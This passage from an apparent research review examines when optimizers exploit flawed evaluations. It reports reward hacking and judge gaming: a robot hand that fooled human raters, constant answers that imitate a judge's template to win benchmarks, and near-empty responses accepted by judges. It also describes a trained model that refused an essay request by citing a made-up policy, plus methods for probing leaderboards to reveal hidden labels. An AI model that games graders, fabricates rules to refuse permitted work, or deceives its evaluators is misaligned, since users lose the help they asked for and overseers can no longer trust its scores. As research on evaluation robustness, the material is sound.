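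Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. Developers often penalize a language model in training for moving away from its original behaviour, in the hope that its scores will stay reliable. But a model could behave as before 99 per cent of the time and produce an output whose score is far too high in the other 1 per cent. Its average score would be very high, yet by the usual measure its behaviour would hardly have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily high average score.

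They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores, although it could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Light tails are not enough if error and quality are related. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, errors have a standard deviation of 2 for candidates of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to middling candidates with large positive errors, so even the most extreme selection can't raise average quality above 1. A human judge could easily be like this, reliable about excellent and terrible work but unreliable about anything in between.

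Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that when goal and error both have light tails, a relationship between them does not change the nature of the effect. The middling candidates example suggests that this can't hold for every kind of relationship. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which reviews results for several families of distributions, adds that the error's tail matters mainly relative to the goal's.

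Other recent theory covers best-of-n sampling, another form of the worked example, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. Quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when quality rises steadily and when sampling leads to reward hacking.

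Keeping an evaluation secret does not change how its errors are distributed. Making it complex might change the distribution in either direction.

### When optimizing a proxy turns harmful

Picking from a fixed set of candidates is simpler than reinforcement learning, in which an agent changes its behaviour gradually. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the gradual case in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. For each world they generated a true reward and a series of proxies of varying closeness to it. As they optimized each proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rewards were random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often proxies that people design will fail, but it shows that the effect is common without being universal.

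The explanation is geometric. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through it. Suppose someone wants to get as far north as possible but has instructions to go as far north-east as possible. Walking north-east also takes her north until she meets a wall that runs 30 degrees south of east. Each metre along the wall still takes her about 0.26 metres further north-east, so she follows it, but it also takes her half a metre south. This will happen even if she has no idea where north is, as long as she keeps following her instructions once she reaches the wall.

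Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when an optimizer should stop. If θ is the largest angle by which the proxy might differ from the goal, the optimizer should stop when its gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the rate it would get by moving straight in the proxy's direction. For the walker, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is about 0.71. Her rate of progress is 1 in the open and 0.26 along the wall, so she should stop when she reaches the wall.

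In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world, because it stops as soon as reward might fall for any goal within the angle θ. It also fails if θ is set too low, so somebody has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is, which is harder when the evaluation is complex.

### The cost of blind search

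Opacity does protect against flaws that are hard to reach by accident. Suppose a blind search hits a flaw with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. The search therefore needs about 3/p trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw, or about 3,000 trials if one candidate in 1,000 exploits it. Thompson's search for a tone-detecting circuit used about 250,000 evaluations. In a blind search, that many would give the same chance of finding a flaw that around one candidate in 80,000 exploits.

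Suppose an exploit needs five separate changes, and a trial has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. If only the complete exploit raises the score, the search has to make all five changes at once. The chance of that is 1 in 100⁵, so it takes 10 billion trials on average. If instead each change raises the score a little and the search keeps it, each change takes about 100 trials and the whole exploit takes about 500. At one trial per second, the first search takes more than 300 years and the second takes about eight minutes.

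The same arithmetic applies to useful solutions, which is why people who design evaluations often give partial credit. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders gave faster and better results than counting how many touched. They also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles on problems that lack a smooth score.

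Egashira and colleagues tested how a model's chance of stumbling on a flaw affects whether it learns to exploit it. They set the grader to accept any answer, right or wrong, that contained a chosen three-word phrase, and trained OLMo separately for each of about 60 phrases. Before training, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of the model's answers, which were usually worse than average. Rewarding that phrase led the model to repeat the prompt over and over, and its accuracy fell to about 2 per cent. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it appeared in only 5.9 per cent of answers before training. When that phrase was rewarded, the model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

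So a search can come across a flaw regularly and still not exploit it. Egashira and colleagues' explanation is that correct answers earn rewards too, so training spreads habits that accompany correct answers, and a rare phrase that accompanies wrong ones dies out. "Add the first" was even rarer, at 5.1 per cent, but it still spread along with the correct answers it accompanied, and accuracy stalled at 72 per cent.

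*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, similarly concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often the grader makes it than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one of the studies, researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. Training led models to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

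These odds depend on what proposes the candidates as well as on the flaw. A language model trained on a lot of code for similar graders might readily propose, in a single suggestion, five changes that random mutation would almost never combine.

### Whether noise protects

A defender of opacity might argue that an evaluation can be too noisy to exploit, because random scores give selection no consistent differences to act on. Whether noise prevents exploitation depends partly on whether it changes each time the evaluator scores the same candidate.

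If the noise is independent from one score to the next, the optimizer can average it out. The average of m scores has √m times less noise than a single score. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and an exploit is worth 1 point. Averaging 400 scores reduces the noise to half a point, which is enough to detect the exploit. The optimizer doesn't have to score one candidate 400 times, because a training run that scores thousands of answers in effect averages over all the answers that share a feature. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of scores needed to detect the exploit, but detecting a real improvement worth 1 point takes just as many.

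Consider a grader that passes 80 per cent of good answers, 30 per cent of ordinary bad answers, and every bad answer that contains a certain phrase. Suppose the evaluator replaces half of the verdicts, chosen at random, with coin tosses. The pass rates become 65, 40 and 75 per cent. The gaps have halved, but the order is the same, so bad answers with the phrase are still the most likely to pass.

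For a grader whose errors are random, Rad and colleagues show that learning depends on

J = pass rate of good answers − pass rate of bad answers.

If J is above zero, the model learns, but more slowly as J gets smaller. If J is zero, it drifts without improving, and if J is negative, the bad answers take over. Replacing every verdict with a coin toss would stop all exploitation, but it would also stop all learning because J would be zero.

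Experiments confirm that training can tolerate a lot of random noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks in which the grader wrongly passed some bad answers and wrongly failed some good ones. The average unit-test score peaked at 0.892 when both error rates were 5 per cent, and still reached 0.851 when both were 40 per cent. But Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of its rewards were flipped.

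Egashira and colleagues compared random grading errors with an exploitable one. With an accurate grader, Qwen reached 85.6 per cent accuracy on the arithmetic problems. When the grader passed half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen still reached 82.2 per cent. When the grader instead passed every answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, as the model learned to write imitation code and make up the code's output.

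Noise gave much better protection when it affected only the exploit. In another set of runs, Egashira and colleagues made the word "python" earn a false pass only some of the time, without changing how correct answers were marked. When the word worked 80 per cent of the time, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with an accurate grader. An evaluator could get a similar effect by switching between a faulty grader and an accurate one. Egashira and colleagues prevented the collapse by using an accurate grader on every second training step, but using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse. Even when switching worked, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning.

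An evaluation can also be erratic in a fixed way, so that a candidate always gets the same score but a slightly different candidate may get a very different one. A search that moves by small steps will do badly here, because one candidate's score is a poor guide to its neighbours' scores. But the search can still sample at random and keep the highest scorer, and the optimizer's curse then applies in full. Scoring a candidate again doesn't expose the error, because the error is the same every time. The jumps in score also hide small real improvements, so the evaluation is hard to learn from but still exploitable.

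An evaluation is useful for training only if it gives better candidates better scores, even when the improvement is small. An exploit that builds up in small steps also depends on each step raising the score. Designers can deliberately give partial credit for quality, but they can't make sure that exploiting a flaw earns none unless they know about the flaw.

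## Experiments on optimizing against judges too complex to write down

Testing whether complexity protects an evaluation requires a judge whose rule nobody can state in full. Researchers have used human raters, reward models and language models that grade answers. In the usual design, the optimizer maximizes one judge's scores. A second, more trusted judge grades the same answers, but the optimizer never receives those scores. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's fall, the optimizer is probably gaming the first judge.

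### A robot hand and its human raters

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's opinions instead of a scoring formula. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network called a reward predictor learned to score clips in a way that explained these choices, on the assumption that

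P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

A clip that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. The agent used reinforcement learning to raise its predicted score, and people compared new clips as its behaviour changed.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The agent receives its observations of the simulated world and the predicted score, while the raters' choices go to the reward predictor. The agent had no information that raters existed, that they were watching a flat picture, or that they might have trouble judging depth. Presumably the hand drifted in front of the object at some point, raters preferred those clips,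 and the predictor learned to give such positions high scores. The agent could then learn the behavior just by pursuing high scores.

The agents could fool the raters because the picture gave too little information about depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. The announcement doesn't report how often agents fooled their raters, so this is another anecdote, though the judges were real people.

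The method can also turn a few human judgements into many scores. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The reward predictor scored all of the robot's roughly 70 hours of experience. An optimizer can therefore get as many scores as it needs from a copy of a slow and expensive judge, and can exploit the copy's errors as well as the judge's. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the copy captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

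### A gold judge and its copies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how misleading such a copy can be. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. For 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labeled the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these proxies and checked how the gold model scored the results.

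The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which only samples answers and ranks them by the proxy's scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model never receives a score and doesn't learn anything, so it cannot find out which answers the judge scores highly.

The amount of optimization is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which records how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally produce. If someone always takes the first answer that falls in the top 1 per cent, the distance is log 100, or about 4.6 units, called nats. For best-of-n sampling it is

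KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With 1,000 samples this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. The researchers found simpler curves when they used the square root of this distance, d = √KL, which is 2.43 for 1,000 samples. If the gold score R starts at zero, the curves are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α controls the early gains and β controls how soon they reverse, and both can depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.00 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples. It would then fall to 0.95 with 1,000 samples and to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

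One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold judge at 0.48. Among 100, its top choice was a confused description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold judge at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that both judges scored highly. Results for individual questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

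The paper attributes the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that selection produced answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. Consistent with this explanation, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked after almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If exploitation had depended on working out how the judge behaved, the larger model would probably have had an advantage. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and both models were weak by today's standards.

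A proxy's accuracy, rather than its complexity, seems to protect it from exploitation. The larger proxies were harder to exploit, but they also predicted the gold judge's choices better. Giving a proxy of fixed size more training data also helped, and the paper reports weak evidence that equally accurate proxies are equally robust, whatever their size. The protection can be considerable. In an explanation of the mathematics, OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples to get that far.

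The gold judge is a network, and the paper notes that its design leaves out errors people make when labeling answers, such as those of the raters who watched the robot hand. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4's preferences as the trusted measure and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

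### Constant answers that win

Language models now do much of the grading that people used to do, both in training and in public benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three of these benchmarks with "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The best null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best real models scored 82.6 and 8.96.

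The researchers treated the benchmarks' questions as private. They could send text to the judge and see how likely it was to prefer their answer, but they could not inspect its parameters. Their constant answer had two parts. They wrote the first by hand, based on the template in which the judge receives answers. It imitated the end of that template and the start of a new one, in which the question was "Output nothing" and both answers were blank. The judge treated this fake comparison as the real one. The second part was a string of apparent nonsense found by random search, which made random changes to the string, tested each version on a few public questions from another source, and kept the best one.

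Against GPT-4, most of the success came from the handwritten text, which required knowledge of the evaluator and won 76.8 per cent of the time on its own. Searching for a string without this text was ineffective, and simple appeals for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of the time. When the judge was one of two open Llama 3 models, the handwritten text alone won only 2.9 and 0.4 per cent of the time, but adding a random search that used only the judge's responses raised these figures to 95.4 and 95.1 per cent.

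Secrecy made little difference in these tests. When the researchers let the search use the real benchmark questions, the win rates against the Llama judges rose to 99.8 and 99.4 per cent, so keeping the questions private had lowered them by only about four points. When the researchers hid the exact wording of the form and let the search use only paraphrases, the resulting answer still won 92.1 per cent of the time on the original form, with the smaller Llama model as judge. A human reader would have rejected the constant answer every time. Yet on ordinary answers, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual people did. Good agreement on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how a judge will treat answers selected to beat it.

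A model can start producing such answers on its own during training. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model on reasoning problems when its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it, but it kept accepting these openings.

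Zhao and colleagues then tried ten nearly empty responses on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" 69 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 22 per cent and Claude 4 about 1 per cent. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it 12 per cent of the time, and they report that larger judges were often more vulnerable. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several judgements, did not reliably prevent these errors.

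Earlier research on image classifiers gives reason to doubt judges that seem hard to exploit. A classifier's gradient shows how small changes to an image would alter the output, and attackers use it to find changes that cause mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding this information, which attackers could get around. As *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains, hiding the gradient makes a successful attack harder to find but doesn't remove it. A strong sign of this problem is that attacks without access to the network's internals succeed where attacks with full access fail. Researchers later treated a list of five such signs as a complete test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) showed that it misses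 some cases. An evaluation that has survived known attacks may therefore still have flaws that a different attack would find.

### Judges checked during training

By 2026, developers were often training language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the scoring rule partly explicit, but deciding whether a paragraph about a drug "explains the main risks" still depends on a judge that nobody can fully describe.

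Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions without showing it the rubrics. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three stronger models from different companies whether the model deserved the credit it had just begun to earn on new criteria. At first, all three rejected 39 per cent of the new credit on medical questions and 63 per cent on science questions. These figures rose to 65 and 75 per cent during training. They are likely to be underestimates, because credit counted as deserved if even one of the three models approved it.

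The judge made ordinary mistakes. In about a third of them, a criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer that contained only one. In others, it gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for covering roughly the right topic. Training produced more of these mistakes, much as one would expect from the optimizer's curse, but hardly changed the mix.

The researchers also measured how far the model's usual answers differed from those it would give if it could read the rubric. The difference shrank at first, so the model was learning from scores alone to write roughly what the hidden rubrics asked for. With the weak judge, however, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow partway through training, at about the point where scores from the three stronger models stopped improving, even though the weak judge's scores kept rising. A model that was gaming its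 judge by working out the hidden rubric should have kept getting closer to it, so this result looks more like selection for the judge's errors.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiments with planted biases that Gupta and Joshi cite in their review. The planted flaws included bonuses for certain words and for self-praise. As Egashira and colleagues' explanation would suggest, training exploited a bonus sooner if the rewarded habit already accompanied good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 478. Training never exploited two of the flaws, a bonus for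 phrases of blessing on instruction-following tasks and a bonus for a particular layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that both habits were too rare for training to find in the time available. If so, the model's existing habits protected the judge, and a different model or a longer run might have found the flaws.

Random weights, one of the defences on Manheim's list, have also been tested. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the trusted reference. On a set of difficult medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. The researchers then ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was certain to be rewarded.

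Ignoring a random selection of about half the criteria at each step slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the largest model's reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the fixed rubric. The average reference score late in training was 7 points higher with random selection. The gain was 2 points on the medical questions, and there was none in one test with the smallest model. Random selection does not change which answers score best on average, so a habit that satisfies many criteria is still rewarded. It mainly adds noise to the rewards for answers that depend on a single criterion. This protection weakens if the rubric contains several versions of the same criterion. If each has a half chance of being ignored, three near-duplicates are all ignored at once only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by ignoring such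 groups as a unit.

### When the trusted judge fails too

These experiments depend on the second judge being trustworthy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used those as judges for training other models. Some of the small judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. Every model trained against a judge that scored immediately ended up gaming it. Using a larger judge delayed the gaming and let the gold score peak higher, but the score still fell.

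The models trained against judges that reasoned first kept improving according to the gold judge, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found it had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy.

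The gold judge gave these answers high scores although the model had never been trained on its scores. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still missed it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The model scored 89.6 per cent for creative writing on that benchmark, above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. A small model that answered without reasoning first had found a strategy that fooled two much stronger judges, at least one of which could reason at length.

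The small judges had learned by copying the gold judge's written reasoning, and they may have copied its weaknesses too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, each model trained against one of them fooled only that judge. Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict these results. One of the judges that scored immediately agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the small reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training against the two had very different results.

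This makes the other experiments of 2026 somewhat less certain, since they also use language models as references. Mahmoud and colleagues partly guard against the problem by using three models from different companies. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the reference could not make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose. A reference that shared the training judge's weaknesses would tend to hide gaming, so the true amount of gaming could be higher than either study found.

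### Judges that held up better

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a more accurate judge, gpt-oss-120b. It agreed with the three stronger models on 92 per cent of criteria, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-4o-mini on medical questions and 76 per cent on science. Of the new credit gpt-oss-120b gave, the share that all three stronger models rejected stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, whereas the one trained with GPT-4o-mini had peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

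Even so, the model learned to exploit what the rubrics left out, which a more accurate judge can't correct for. The three strong models compared its medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric, they chose the new answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it they chose the old answers on 78.4 per cent. The new answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

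Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by training it on answers like those that had fooled it. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The smaller of the two judges they trained this way almost never accepted the ten nearly empty responses, and the larger one accepted them at most about 5 per cent of the time in the tests on general questions. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers. None of the ten responses had appeared in its training, so it had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But ten fixed responses are an easier test than a search for new ones.

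The most robust result came from an evaluation that the attacker could read in full. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that ask for a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, and had eleven language models write rubrics for grading the answers. The attacker, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and tried to write the highest-scoring answer it could, honest or not. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents supplied reported no trials of prevention. One model's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as a lack of effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the gap in the evidence scored 36.

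Across 150 tasks, the attacker's dishonest answer matched or beat the honest one on 8 per cent of tasks when the best model wrote the rubrics and 26 per cent when the worst did. These rates are uncertain, because on one set of 45 answers the share counted as successful attacks ranged from 33 to 76 per cent depending on how the researchers set up the final check. Qin and colleagues also tried rubrics based on a certificate for each task, which lists the claims that the evidence does and does not allow. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the attacker never succeeded against these rubrics, but it succeeded at least 36 per cent of the time against rubrics the models wrote. The comparison is biased towards the certificate-based rubrics, because the final check also used the certificates to decide which answers were dishonest. But the attacker could read these rubrics in full, so opacity does not explain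 their resistance.

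## What theory says a secret evaluation protects

Secrecy is easier to analyse than complexity because each score an evaluator returns reveals a limited and calculable amount of information. Most of the theory is about secret data, where the optimizer knows the scoring rule but not the answers it has to match. Economists and computer scientists have also studied how people respond to secret rules.

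### How repeated scoring wears out a held-out test

Scoring a system on held-out cases, known as the *holdout method*, works because those cases had no influence on the system. If they are a random sample, the score can be wrong only through the luck of the draw, and luck has known limits. Suppose a developer fixes k systems in advance and scores them all on the same n cases. As Blum and Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015), the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

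2k × e^(−2ε²n).

Scoring many systems on the same data does little harm in itself. With 4,000 cases, a single system's score will be within about 2.1 percentage points of the truth 95 per cent of the time. With a million systems, all the scores will be within about 4.7 points just as often.

Once a score influences what somebody tries next, the next system depends on the held-out data and the formula no longer applies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists some ordinary ways this happens, such as tuning a system's settings, choosing which variables to include, and deciding when to stop training.

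Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, regularly faces this problem. Entrants typically receive the test cases without the correct labels and submit their guesses. Kaggle scores each submission on some of the hidden labels and posts the result on a public leaderboard. Entrants can then try again. Kaggle keeps the other labels for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on such a leaderboard, nicknamed "wacky boosting" by Hardt, that ignores the test cases. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and the score is the percentage of correct guesses. The attacker chooses the labels in k submissions by coin toss, submits them all, and keeps the ones that score above 50 per cent. For each case, he then enters a 1 if most of the kept submissions have a 1 there, and a 0 otherwise.

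An example with 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions shows why this works. A random submission gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.79 percentage points. Submissions that score above 50 per cent do so by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.63 points, so a kept submission has a 50.63 per cent chance of being right about any given hidden label. About 200 submissions are kept. On each label, an average of 101.3 of their 200 votes will be correct, with a standard deviation of 7.1, and the majority will be correct about 57 per cent of the time.

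In general, each vote's advantage is proportional to 1/√n, and pooling the votes multiplies it by something proportional to √k. As long as k is well below n, the gain over guessing is roughly

0.23 × √(k/n),

so four times as many submissions will double it. The final submission scores about 57 per cent on the 4,000 hidden labels but 50 per cent on fresh ones, because its guesses about other cases had no effect on which submissions the attacker kept. Blum and Hardt found this pattern in a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels and 8,000 others. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, makes no difference, since in theory the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n, or 1.6 points here.

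Only the last submission in this attack depends on any earlier score. The formula for systems fixed in advance still covers the 400 random submissions, and all their scores are probably within 3.5 points of the truth, but the score of the final submission, which combines them, is off by 7 points.

Hardt also tried a version of the attack on a simulation of the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle competition with a prize pool of $3 million. The labels there were numbers, so instead of tossing coins he mixed two existing solutions at random and kept the mixtures that scored better than average. The attack rose from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard in about 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one real team made. Hardt did not have the true labels and had to model them from information Kaggle had released, so the exact ranks depend on his assumptions. A team might also try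 variations, keep the ones that score well and average them without meaning to game the leaderboard.

### What understanding the scoring formula adds

Wacky boosting makes very little use of how the score arises. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, made full use of it in a real competition on cervical cancer screening. Contestants had to sort 512 test images into three types by giving a probability for each type. Kaggle returned the log-loss, for which zero is perfect:

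log-loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log(probability given to the correct type).

Whitehill realized he could choose the probabilities so that the loss would reveal the labels. His example has two images. For the first, the contestant gives type 1 a probability of e^(−2), type 2 a probability of e^(−1), and type 3 the rest. For the second, the probabilities are e^(−8), e^(−4) and the rest. The nine possible combinations of labels produce nine different losses, from 0.36 to 5. A loss of 3 can only mean that the first image is type 1 and the second is type 2, since (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.

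In the competition he mostly probed six images at a time, which gives 729 combinations. He assigned a probability of one third to every type for the images he had not yet reached, so that they added a known amount to the loss. He could not go beyond six, because with more combinations some of the losses were too close together to tell apart. After 98 rounds, without training a classifier, he had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, which put him 4th of 848 on the leaderboard.

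With 98 submissions, wacky boosting would get only about 60 per cent of 512 labels right, even if there were two types of image instead of three. Some of the difference comes from the log-loss, which carries more information than a count of correct answers. But understanding the metric also helps when the evaluator reports only accuracy. Somebody who knows that accuracy is an average over cases can change one guess at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This reveals n two-way labels in n + 1 submissions, whereas wacky boosting would get about 71 per cent of them right with the same number. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a result by Erdős and Rényi that a number of well-designed submissions proportional to n ÷ log n is enough to reveal all the labels.

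Neither kind of attack works on labels that have never affected a returned score. The competition's final ranking used a test set about four times as large. Whitehill had assigned a probability of one third to each class for every image he had not probed, and he fell to 225th, still ahead of more than 600 entrants. The organizers had left the 512 exposed images in the final test, so his perfect answers to a quarter of it counted. He recommends ranking contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

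### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues offer a general way to bound how much returning scores to an optimizer raises its chance of getting a misleading one. If everything the optimizer has learned from the held-out data would fit into b bits, or b yes-or-no answers, it can have arrived at no more than 2^b different systems, one for each possible string of answers. Its chance of getting a misleading score is therefore at most 2^b times the chance for a system fixed in advance.

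With 4,000 cases, an evaluator can reveal about 23 bits and still be 95 per cent sure that the next system's score is within 5 percentage points of its true value. If the margin is 10 points, the evaluator can reveal about 110 bits. A score rounded to the nearest whole per cent carries up to 6.7 bits, so the guarantee lasts for 3 such scores at the 5-point margin and 16 at the 10-point margin. These are worst-case figures, so an exploit may never happen even after the guarantee runs out. But the argument comes nowhere near covering a training run that collects thousands of scores from the same 4,000 cases.

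A single-use test reveals nothing to the optimizer, because the optimizer never receives the result. The test requires only that the cases are a fair sample and that nobody has leaked them. However, every new round needs new data. Splitting 4,000 cases into ten single-use tests allows ten rounds, but each score is then accurate only to within about 7 points.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. If the margin is 2 points, the reported score can change only about 50 times, however many submissions arrive, and this limits the information that leaks out. Most of wacky boosting's random submissions would earn no new score at all. The Ladder places no limit on the number of submissions or on how cleverly entrants choose them. With k submissions, its error is at most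 of the order of

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3).

This guarantee is weak for a small test. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the formula in Blum and Hardt's proof allows an error of roughly 20 points, which is more than wacky boosting achieves against an ordinary leaderboard. With a million labels and 400 submissions, the allowed error falls below 4 points. The guarantee is valuable because the allowed error grows slowly with the number of submissions. With 4,000 labels, a billion submissions would raise it only to about 30 points.

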